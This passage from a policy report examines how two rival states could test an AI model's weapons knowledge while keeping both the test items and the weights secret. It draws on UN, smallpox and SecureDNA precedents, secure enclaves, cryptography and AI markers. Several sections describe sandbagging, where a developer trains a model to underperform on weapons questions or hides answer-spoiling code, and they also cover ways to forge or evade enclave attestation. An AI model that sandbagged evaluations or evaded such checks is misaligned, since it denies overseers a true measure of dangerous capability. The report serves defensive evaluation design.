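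The Council met to discuss the declaration on 19 December. Syria's ambassador attended but took no part, explaining that he and the other elected members could not evaluate a text they had not seen in full (UN News, *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*, 2002). Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had approved *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) the day before, judging that Iraq had already given the UN most of the information in some form. When a journalist asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan whether giving the text only to the permanent members was democratic, he replied that the Council was "a master of its own deliberations" (Scoop, *UNSC decides to release Iraqi declaration to some*).

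There was a reasonable argument for unequal access, because all five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and so had less to learn from Iraq's designs than Syria did. But unequal access also gave them time and a better basis for argument in a debate that was partly about going to war. The same reasoning applied to AI would let the states with the most advanced weapons programmes read the test items, and those are likely to be the states being tested.

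Editing a report can also reveal which parts of it are most sensitive. The permanent members also received the UN's edited version, according to Dawn, so they could compare it with the full text and see which passages the experts thought too dangerous to circulate. Those passages indicate what matters in a weapons programme. If a custodian publishes a shortened report for most states and gives a fuller one to a few, those few can likewise see what it considered too dangerous to share widely.

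### The inspectors' archive

The inspectors who edited the chemical and biological part worked for UNMOVIC, the UN commission set up in 1999 to check that Iraq had disarmed. They left Iraq just before the American invasion of 2003. The Council ended the commission's mandate in June 2007 and then had to decide what to do with its files and those of its predecessor, UNSCOM.

*Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008), by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, lists the main kinds of sensitive material in the archive. Some came from Iraq or the inspectors, such as declarations, purchasing records and inspection reports. Governments had supplied other material in confidence, including intelligence and overhead imagery. The files also named companies and countries that had sold Iraq what it needed. The archive therefore held several states' secrets, which makes it the closest of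 these precedents to a shared item bank.

The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) sets the access rules. "Confidential" files stay closed for 30 years and "strictly confidential" ones for 60. After that, the Secretary-General reviews them every five years, consults any government that supplied the information in confidence, and may recommend their release. States and bodies such as the IAEA and the OPCW can ask for earlier access. A three-member committee considers each request and makes a recommendation to the Council. The UN later appointed senior officials from its disarmament, legal and political departments as the committee's members.

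Under a "non-objection" procedure, a recommendation for release or early access passes unless a Council member objects. The United States, Russia and China can each keep a file closed alone, but a country outside the Council cannot. A similar rule might suit an item bank, since A and B would both rather wait for access than risk a leak. But it would also let either state block an investigation into items it had tampered with, so the custodian would need a separate rule for auditors.

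In November 2007, the Council asked how the UN planned to improve the archive's physical security. The UN was still creating the secure storage area when the Secretary-General reported in June 2008, over three months after UNMOVIC had closed. Sorting the papers was laborious. UNMOVIC had 14 employees left for the job, and its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told Arms Control Today that most documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information. A custodian could avoid much of this work by marking each item's sensitivity when it is written, though it would still have to sort the test transcripts afterwards.

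### The vials in the New York office

In August 2007, staff packing up UNMOVIC's New York office found two small plastic packages of metal and glass containers. UNSCOM inspectors had taken them in 1996 from Al Muthanna, a former Iraqi chemical weapons site, according to UN News' *UN weapons inspectors say archived vials from Iraq pose no immediate threat*. One package held unknown liquids. The only record of its contents was an inventory from the inspection, which indicated that one item might contain phosgene, an old chemical warfare agent, according to the UN's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

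The FBI took the packages away. Tests found solvents and harmless compounds such as camphor, but no warfare agents, according to Oneindia (2007). By then, a false media report of nerve gas had affected stock markets. Buchanan told the Taipei Times (2007) that the substances had come to New York "by mistake" and that the office had no facilities to handle them. He said the inspectors had sent much of their material to government laboratories in other countries, probably because they could not analyse it in Iraq.

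The mistake hurt nobody, but an inspection body had kept a possible chemical weapon in a city office for up to 11 years without noticing. It had an inventory, but nobody had been checking it against the shelves. A custodian of test items would face a similar risk with old laptops, backup drives and draft questions. Regular counts by someone outside the custodian's organization would help, provided that person could check the files without reading them. Hashes make this possible for files the custodian has recorded, but they would not reveal an unrecorded copy.

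UNMOVIC's inspectors also wrote a compendium that combined their documents, reports and interviews into one account of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNMOVIC told the UN Security Council that it had removed the names of companies, countries and individuals from the public version, along with technical information that could assist weapons development. According to the foreword to UNMOVIC (2007), the editors removed many technical details or made them more general. The unedited compendium is probably more useful to a weapons programme than the same facts scattered across thousands of files, because the inspectors had already worked out how the facts fitted together.

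### Smallpox, held by two rivals

By international agreement, two rival states hold the authorised stocks of smallpox virus. The United States keeps its stock at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and Russia keeps its stock at VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both laboratories but does not run them. According to WHO (2017), a report on an inspection in Atlanta, the CDC remains responsible for safe storage and the report places none of that responsibility on the WHO. Inspectors can ask for a plan to correct faults, and after that inspection they asked for one within 30 days.

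Independent experts carry out the inspections, usually after the laboratory has been shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, according to the WHO. This lets them enter rooms that are hard to visit while live virus is in use, but they see less of how people behave when working with it, which would be the greater worry with a custodian.

WHO member states asked in 2007 for each store to be inspected every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections since 2009, eight at the CDC in Atlanta and seven at VECTOR. They have not always kept to the two-year schedule. VECTOR went four years and eight months without an inspection, from February 2019 to October 2023, and the CDC went three years. Both gaps overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic.

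The system has kept working despite bad relations. Russia admitted inspectors in 2023 and 2025, during its war in Ukraine. The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026. One of its official reasons was that the organisation could not show independence from its members' political influence (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). WHO inspectors still visited Atlanta three months later. They found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan (WHO, 2026).

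Practical reasons probably explain why the virus was not given to a neutral holder. The two countries already had stocks, secure laboratories and research they wanted to continue, whereas the WHO would have needed its own laboratory and would have had to accept the responsibility it now disclaims. The arrangement was also meant to be temporary. The WHO first planned to have both stocks destroyed in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Its member states have repeatedly postponed this, most recently in 2024, and plan another review for 2029, according to the WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

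Keeping smallpox in two stores works because Russia and the United States each already have the virus, so neither would gain much by stealing the other's. In an AI test, A's test items and B's model are different secrets, and each state wants to see the other's. If each state kept its own secret under inspection, the secrets would be about as safe as they are now, but no test could take place until somebody brought the items and the model together.

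Inspectors also see only the stores that states have declared. In 2014 a US Food and Drug Administration researcher found decades-old smallpox vials in a storage unit near Washington, outside the authorised system. A later review found that neither of the two agencies involved had made any one person responsible for the space, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. Physical custody also gives less protection once the information needed to make the material is public. A WHO committee noted in 2021 that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its genetic sequence before that country reported its first case.

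### How SecureDNA checks orders it cannot read

Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories should refuse to make parts of dangerous pathogens, but a customer's order may be a trade secret, and a full list of what to refuse would help people evade the check. This resembles the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. In late 2022, the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland launched a system that tries to keep both the order and the list secret.

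Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain how the DNA screening system works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. The team came from the United States, China, Israel and Europe, and included staff of China National GeneBank.

1. Software at the DNA company cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, the shortest of them 30 DNA letters long. It also translates the order into protein sequences and cuts those up.

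2. The company could turn each piece into a hash and compare it with hashes of known hazards. This would be unsafe. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) pieces of 30 letters, and a determined attacker could work through the likely ones until the hashes matched. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that also depends on a secret key, which neither the company nor the database holds.

3. The company hides each piece before sending it to the servers that hold the key. A toy example with multiplication shows the trick. Let the piece be the number 7. The company multiplies it by a random 5 and sends 35. The server multiplies by its key, 3, and returns 105. The company divides by 5 and gets 21, which is 7 times the key. The server never saw the 7. Here the company could find the key by dividing 21 by 7, so the real system replaces multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly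 reverse.

4. Several servers share the key. In the paper's example there are five, and any three can do the calculation together without putting the key back together. One or two learn nothing about it. The servers refresh their shares regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between refreshes.

5. The company sends the finished hashes to a database, which holds hazards hashed with the same key. The database looks for matches and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed, dated record of which version of the list it used.

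6. The servers limit how many pieces a company can check, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by trying millions of sequences.

Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denial involved a close relative of a listed hazard.

The list covers toxins and pathogens subject to American, Chinese or EU export controls, or to those of the Australia Group, whose member states coordinate such controls. It also includes viruses that the scientific literature describes as possible causes of pandemics. Each entry has a regional tag so that a refusal follows local law. Such tags are a useful precedent for an item bank because they would let the United States and China share a system without agreeing on every hazard.

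Accounts differ on who sees the whole list. Baum and colleagues write that by design nobody does, since scientists can add a hazard without showing it to the people who run the servers, or even to each other. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an outside review based partly on the source code, describes a curator who fills the list and is the only party meant to see it in plain form. The foundation also generates the secret key, issues the certificates the parties use to recognise each other and releases the software. In the 2024 prototype it ran the servers too. Splitting a key between servers makes theft harder but gives little protection against an organisation that created the key and runs all the machines. If A, B and the custodian each ran some of the servers, and the calculation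 needed all of them, no party could use the key alone, but any one of them could stop every test by switching its servers off.

The reviewers found a flaw in how the parts of the system identified each other, though they did not assess the design of the underlying cryptography. The company could tell which server it had reached, but the server could not be sure who was asking, so a corrupt server could pose as an honest company and get around the query limit that protects the list. Version 1.1.0 fixed this in the way the reviewers proposed. The SecureDNA team told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already public, and the reviewers disagreed. An item bank's owners could not treat secrecy as unimportant for that reason, since a leaked item may end up in training data even if the science behind it is already public.

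The method finds only exact matches, so it suits DNA pieces but can't be used to grade a model's written explanation of a laboratory procedure. It might still let B's company check its training data against hashes of A's test items and show that none had leaked into it. But each match would reveal an item to the company, so the custodian would have to retire every item that matched.

SecureDNA also creates new sensitive information, which makes its list of hazards more valuable to steal. Its software predicts altered versions of some hazards that might still work, so that a customer cannot get past the check by changing a few letters of the DNA sequence. The foundation periodically selects a new set of these variants.

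### Who controls secrets that the custodian creates?

A custodian that wrote its own test items would regularly produce new secrets, as UNMOVIC did once with its compendium and SecureDNA does with its variants. By contrast, Libya's drawings and the smallpox virus existed before an international body became involved. Iraq wrote its declaration because the Security Council demanded one, but the declaration described Iraq's own programmes.

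Ownership would be the first difficulty. The UN consults the government that supplied a confidential file before releasing it. If an American and a Chinese biologist wrote a question together for the custodian, no single government would have supplied it, and both states might claim the right to keep it closed or to have a copy. The founding agreement would have to settle this before anyone wrote a question.

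Smallpox offers a precedent for deciding in advance what requires permission to create. In WHO (2004), an advisory committee sent recommendations on genetically engineering the virus, and on putting its genes into related viruses, to a biosafety group and then to another committee for a final decision. A custodian could likewise require people outside its writing team to approve test questions that go beyond published science. Many useful questions would not need this approval, because asking why a known procedure failed can test a model without creating a new procedure.

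The UN can leave its most sensitive Iraqi files closed for 60 years because its daily work does not depend on them. Test items are useful only if people open them and understand them well enough to mark the answers. The custodian could keep the bank small by destroying items after their last use, but it would then have no evidence to show a state that disputed an old result. It would limit both problems if it kept items for a fixed appeals period and then destroyed them in front of both states' observers.

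## How can a secret model be tested on secret questions?

Locks, seals and access rules can protect test items between tests. But during a test, the items and the model have to be on the same machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy both. Engineers have tried to prevent this with secure enclaves, most recently in a 2026 pilot in which outside evaluators put unpublished questions to a Google model. The pilot showed that organisations on good terms can run such a test. Two hostile states would need much stronger guarantees, and even with a perfect enclave, people would still have to write the questions and judge the answers.

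### How a secure enclave works

An enclave is meant to prevent two failures that are possible on an ordinary computer. The operator can read anything in the computer's memory, which Trask and colleagues call a failure of privacy. The operator can also promise to run one program, run a different one and send back invented results, which they call a failure of veracity.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, a fake enclave could pass for a real one.

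The chip encrypts memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who examined the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

An enclave still has to decrypt data inside its protected area to compute with them, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains, so secrecy depends on the hardware keeping everyone else out. For AI the weak point may be the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a language model's arithmetic. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) says that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs do not ensure the confidentiality of data in memory, though ordinary processors can. Operators have to isolate the machine and switch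 it off and on to clear it. A 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot both used an H100.

Attestation deals with veracity. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation σ as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

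Here sk is the chip's private key and the nonce is a random number the checker has just generated. The checker uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches both the hash and the nonce. Without the nonce, an operator could replay an attestation from a day when the machine was running approved software.

B's engineers can use a hash only if they know which program it belongs to, and reproducible builds let them check this. The developers publish the source code and set up the build process so that anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. B's engineers can then build the software in their own country and compare hashes. Even one honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch.

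Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, such as the chip's microcode, because the manufacturers keep them closed. Trask and colleagues think this is acceptable for users, since every customer gets the same layers and an operator can't alter them to target one victim. This may be less reassuring to a state whose rival has influence over the manufacturer.

Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, that the security firm found in a real enclave system. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking its measurement, so an insider at Meta could have changed what the software did without changing the hash. A and B would each need engineers who could find such a mistake in a system that had passed attestation.

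### Seven steps to a double-blind test

The imagined test between A and B borrowed its outline from the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out for two parties:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code that puts them to it. They confirm that they want to work together.

2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps at a cloud company, and pays for it.

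3. Each asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.

4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a fake version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.

5. Each uploads its code and its secret material. Either may black out parts of the code.

6. Each reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it.

7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one party or both, as they have agreed.

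The review in step 6 can still work when code is blacked out in step 5, because the enclave checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This check is possible because any program consists of small standard operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which are not secret in themselves. A can then let B's hidden code run without reading it.

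This prevents hidden code from sending A's items to B, but B could still cheat on the test. Code that only adds and multiplies could spoil the model's answers whenever a question seems to be about weapons, and B has good reason to want a low score. A might therefore refuse any hidden code in the software that runs the model, but B could still train the same behaviour into the weights, where no code review would find it.

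Keeping the test items secret makes that second route harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal, points out that a developer who knew the test's content could train a model to underperform on those tasks. If B hadn't seen the items, it would have to train its model to hide what it knows about whole subjects, which would give the testers more chances to notice.

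In the procedure of Trask and colleagues, the parties upload their secrets before approving each other's code, and rely on the enclave not to run anything until they have done so. States A and B would do better to approve the code first, as they did in the imagined test, because a flaw in the approval software would then expose nothing.

### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
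|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model with secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology set | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons, then a private set from Singapore |
| Evaluator | UK AISI | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Machine | An NVIDIA H100 at Microsoft's cloud service | An NVIDIA H100 at Google's cloud service |
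| Who checked the attestation | Services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft | Services run by Google |

The 2024 trial tested how the parties would agree on and set up a test more than how well their secrets would be protected. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on a test and run it, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. (Beers and Toner write only that the run itself took under two hours.) The evaluators could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a real developer would want to hide. The process also exposed a lot of technical detail, and feedback from the trial favoured simpler summaries of the guarantees, like the padlock in a web browser.

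Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. These prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw harmful content out of the model in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes the software used in both 2024 and 2026.

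Some of the pilot's prompts concerned weapons, but it was not a weapons-related test in this report's sense. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that the benchmark measures how well a system resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous behaviour. A model that refuses scores well, even if it is capable of giving dangerous answers. A custodian would test the version without safeguards. Trask and colleagues also publish no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the enclave's results with those of an ordinary test.

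They acknowledge three gaps in the protection. First, nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, because running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Second, the source code of the enclave's operating system is open, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but they cannot reproduce an individual build because the process uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

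Google was thus the model's owner, the cloud provider and the verifier. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. The provider normally has no particular interest in the user's data, but here it was the company AVERI needed to hide its prompts from. AVERI was well protected against its prompts accidentally entering Google's training data, the main danger described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), but less protected if Google was determined to read them. A would be foolish to agree to the equivalent test between states, in which B would own the model, run the machine and vouch for its software.

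AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff marked them, although the paper's overview describes only aggregate figures leaving the enclave. This was sensible, because free-text answers need a marker. But it means "double-blind" referred to the weights and the prompts, while the evaluator's staff read both the questions and the model's answers. If those answers had contained real weapons knowledge, AVERI's markers would have learned it.

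The extra computing time seems small. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 NVIDIA article and do not report measuring themselves. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

Larger models are harder to test because they don't fit on one GPU. The pilot's GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone need at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of this kind, but they warned in their account of the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model, even if the messages are encrypted.

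### Publishing the answers as hashes

A much cheaper method needs no enclave, because the developer runs the test alone. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes that experts write questions with short answers and hash the answers before submitting them. They use a deliberately slow hashing method and mix the question into each hash. An auditor then sends each question, without its answer, to the other experts, who return hashes of their own answers. If too few experts answer or the hashes don't match, the auditor drops the question. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers, and a developer can check a model's answer by hashing it in the same way.

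The scheme's main advantage is that the auditor never learns any answers, which would make it a much less tempting target for spies than a custodian with a full item bank. Its main weakness is that, like SecureDNA's screening, it works only for exact matches, so an answer could be the standard name of a chemical but not an explanation of why an experiment failed.

An attacker can also guess the answer. With the settings that Bricman suggests, one processor core takes about a minute to compute a hash. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take one core about a week, or a thousand cores about ten minutes. A language model could speed this up by putting the most likely names first. If the right one were among its first hundred guesses, one core would find it in under two hours. Bricman replies that the aim is only to make such an attack less attractive than other ways of getting the knowledge.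 That may hold for an amateur, but it seems unlikely to hold for a state with a data centre.

The questions are public, so anyone can see what weapons experts consider difficult, and B could train its model to get them wrong. Bricman acknowledges that the protocol cannot make the tested party honest. A mostly wants reassurance from low scores, which B could fake, so hashed answers are ruled out for the real test. They could still help a developer who wants to know how dangerous its own model is.

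### Computing on data that nobody decrypts

Homomorphic encryption comes very close to giving the two states what they want, without a trusted chip. A would encrypt a test item and send it to B, whose computers would run the model on the encrypted item and return an encrypted answer that only A could read. B would learn nothing about the item, and the model's weights would stay on B's computers.

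Secure multi-party computation instead splits the data between servers. Suppose A's secret number is 7. A sends 12 to one server and −5 to another, so the two shares add up to 7. Each server multiplies its share by 3, giving 36 and −15, which add up to 21, or 3 times 7. Neither server knew that the number was 7. (Real systems use numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing.) In an AI test, the multiplier would be one of B's weights and would also have to be secret. The servers would then have to exchange messages to do the multiplications, and a large model requires billions of multiplications for every word it writes.

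Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one) for running generative models with such cryptographic methods. At 200 seconds per token, the imagined test of 150 items, with answers of 500 tokens, would take 15 million seconds, or nearly six months, for a single attempt at each question. Ten attempts would take almost five years. More machines would shorten this, but elicitation depends on trying things quickly and changing course, which is impossible when each token takes more than three minutes.

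Cryptography is much more practical for small, well-defined calculations. In the classic example, which Andrew Yao posed in 1982, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Comparing a secret score with a secret pass mark is the same problem. If A and B each trusted a different team of markers, the two teams could also use cryptography to combine their marks and reveal only the total.

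Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove a statement without revealing the secret that makes it true. B could publish a hash of its weights and later prove that the model with that hash gave a particular answer. This would keep B's weights secret, but B has to run the model to produce the proof, so it would see A's questions. The proof could still help show, using a few public questions, that the model B released was the one the custodian had tested. Duddu and He include these proofs among the methods they find too demanding for large models.

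### An AI model as the go-between

AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers in order to mark them. If a second AI model marked them inside the enclave, no human would need to see the questions and answers together. Shumailov and colleagues argue more generally that a capable model can act as a trusted third party between people who do not trust each other. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code but can answer only "YES" or "NO".

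The paper sets three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one job to the next, the surrounding system must control where information can go, and the model must be good enough at the task. It acknowledges that the resulting guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on how a model behaves rather than on a hard mathematical problem. It also reports a test of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to say whether the points of a network had been coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. The model got 35% of the cases right and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. This is a good reason to test any marker before using it, but a poor guide to how well a current model would mark biology answers, because Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old and an ordinary program can do the colouring task perfectly.

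Duddu and He have built a working version. Their model sits in an enclave and answers questions about a document without revealing the parts that its owner has listed as secret. Even in the enclave, the model could still repeat secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist repeating them word for word and added a monitor that rewrites answers which reveal a secret in other words. They report negligible leakage, even against attackers who knew the defences, and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. They did not consider attacks on the hardware. A custodian's marking program could be simpler, because a program that can output only "right" or "wrong" cannot paraphrase a secret.

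An AI marker would have a different weakness, because B could train its model to phrase good answers so that the marker rejects them. If the marker is an open-weight model, both states can inspect it, but B can also practise against its own copy for months. Shumailov and colleagues mention this drawback of open models. If the marker is secret, B can't practise, but both states have to trust whoever chose it. The custodian could have its own staff re-mark a random sample of answers and mix in control transcripts, an idea taken from chemical laboratories' practice. Fewer people would then read fewer answers, though staff would still see some of them.

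### How much a result can give away

An enclave can block every exit except the one for the result. What comes out there can be measured in bits, one bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. For a test of 400 items, each marked right or wrong, the limits are as follows:

| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Most it can carry |
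|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Total score | 401 | 8.6 bits |
| Separate scores for four subjects, 100 items each | 101⁴ | 26.6 bits |
| A mark for every item | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 400 bits |

These figures are upper limits. If everyone expects a model to pass, they learn very little when it does. The number of bits also doesn't measure the harm done by revealing them. Four hundred marks are of little use to someone who has never seen the items, but A can learn from a single bit, "fail", that B has a dangerous model. A asked for that bit, and B agreed to reveal it.

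The more worrying leak is to B, which can learn something about A's items from its model's scores. Suppose B's ordinary model gets 212 of the 400 items right. B then submits a copy trained to fail every question about one pathogen, and this copy scores 197 on the same items. B now knows that about 15 of the items deal with that pathogen, which is a fair hint of how seriously A's experts take it.

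Bricman describes the simplest form of the same problem, in which someone who learns only the total score can change one answer, take the test again and see whether the total changes. On a test with 400 questions, about 400 repetitions would reveal every mark. Changing many answers at once could reduce that number, but each total carries at most 8.6 bits of information, so recovering an arbitrary set of 400 marks would take at least 47 tests. If each test gave only a pass or fail, it would take at least 400.

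Fresh items are the best defence. If the custodian drew a new set of 400 for each test, luck alone would typically make two scores near 200 differ by about 14 points, so B could not infer much from a drop of 15. But a bank of 3,000 items would last for only seven tests. If the custodian has to reuse items, it can limit how often B may submit a model, much as SecureDNA limits queries, and release a pass or fail instead of a score. However, a pass or fail gives B very little evidence to use if it thinks the marking was wrong.

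Tests that examine a model's internal activity release more information than tests that only score its answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor can record and steer this activity, with controls on the data that leave the enclave. This might help testers notice that a model was deliberately performing below its ability. But the recordings can be far larger than a score, and they come from the part of the model that B most wants to hide. The custodian would probably have to analyse them inside the enclave and release only a short conclusion.

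### Which jobs the technology takes over

With a good enclave, only B needs to hold the weights. B sends them encrypted, and the enclave discards them when it stops. A could also keep its test items at home and send them straight to the enclave, which would remove the need for a central item bank. But B would still object to letting its rival choose the questions. If the states want a common bank from which neither can choose, someone has to hold and look after it between tests.

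A and B no longer need to take the custodian's word that it used the agreed software if their own engineers have read the code, rebuilt it and checked the attestation. That work is slow and requires skill. In 2024, the parties took about 27 minutes to agree on one simple test. At that rate, agreeing separately on 50 ways of asking a question would take about 22 hours. The approved software should therefore let testers decide what to type and restrict only the output.

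The chip's attestation shows that a certain program ran, but experts have to establish whether the test's questions measured anything useful and what score makes a model worrying. People also still have to do some of the marking, even with an AI marker, and help settle disputes. The enclave can make disputes harder to settle. In the 2024 trial, it shut down and removed whatever was left as soon as the results had gone out. This helps secrecy, but if B disputed its marks a week later, there would be no transcripts to re-mark. A and B would have to decide before the test whether to keep an encrypted copy and whose keys it would take to open it.

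## What kind of test site could both sides accept?

The guarantees that Trask and colleagues describe fail if the chip's maker and the machine's operator work together against the enclave's users. A business renting a cloud server can usually accept that risk, because the two companies would gain little by conspiring against a customer. In a test between rival states, a government could order both companies to cooperate, so the states would also have to agree on where the machine is kept, who guards it and what may leave the building.

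### Whose chips?

Suppose A is the United States and B is China. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the enclave chips described so far, are all American. China's weights would be on American chips when its model is tested with American items, and its own test items would be on them when an American model is tested, so China would bear the risk in both cases. Using Chinese chips instead would only shift the risk to the United States.

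*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes how a manufacturer and a spy agency could together issue a valid attestation for a fake enclave. Nothing in the design of attestation prevents this. They could not necessarily read an enclave that was already running, but they could add a fake one to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing. B's engineers would check the signature, find it genuine, and send their weights to a machine whose operator could read them.

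Even a check carried out honestly depends on the chips' manufacturers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The checker uses an Intel service to verify the processor's signature, one NVIDIA service to see whether any certificates are no longer valid, and another to fetch the measurements that an unaltered GPU should report. China would in effect be relying on American companies to confirm that American chips were genuine and unaltered. A site with no outside connection could bring in copies of this information, but the copies would not show which certificates had been withdrawn since the last delivery.

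B's engineers could examine the chips themselves, but they might not detect tampering. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. A and B could buy a large batch of chips and take apart a random sample. If one chip in ten had been altered, the probability that a sample of 30 would include at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But the engineers would still have to recognise the alteration, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem. If every chip had the same hidden flaw, there would also be no clean chip to compare it with. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving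 Monitoring in AI Governance*, is generally hopeful about TEEs (enclaves) but considers the difficulty of auditing hardware their biggest problem.

### When the attacker owns the building

Encrypted memory prevents an operator from simply reading its contents, but an expert with physical access to the machine and plenty of time is much harder to stop. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical threats. Some failures do not require physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a processor flaw that let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations using only software.

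One response is to put the chips in a case that resists or records any attempt to open it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices in enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Nobody seems to have shown that such an enclosure works, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server cases among the things engineers still have to develop. The AViD summary concludes that when the adversary is a state, attestations from hardware inside that state's own data centre are probably not enough on their own.

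For now, the building and its guards have to provide most of the protection. Guarding the building alone would let B take A's items, A take B's weights, or a neutral state take both. The natural answer is for A and B to guard it together, with locks that neither can open alone, and each side's guards would mainly watch the other's.

### Three possible sites

| | Developer's own data centre, with inspectors | Neutral state's facility | Jointly guarded cluster with no outside connection |
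|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights enter | They are already there | B sends or carries them in, encrypted | B's staff carry them in, encrypted |
| How the items enter | The custodian sends or carries them in, encrypted | The same | The custodian's staff carry them in, encrypted |
| Who holds the keys | B for the weights, the custodian for the items | The same, but the host controls the machine | B and the custodian, each entering its own key on site |
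| How deletion is shown | Inspectors watch B destroy whatever held items | The enclave discards its keys, and both sides may send witnesses | Both sides watch the erasure, and the hardware stays in the building |
| Who could cheat most easily | B | The host, perhaps with the chip's maker | Anyone who can get something past the other side's guards |

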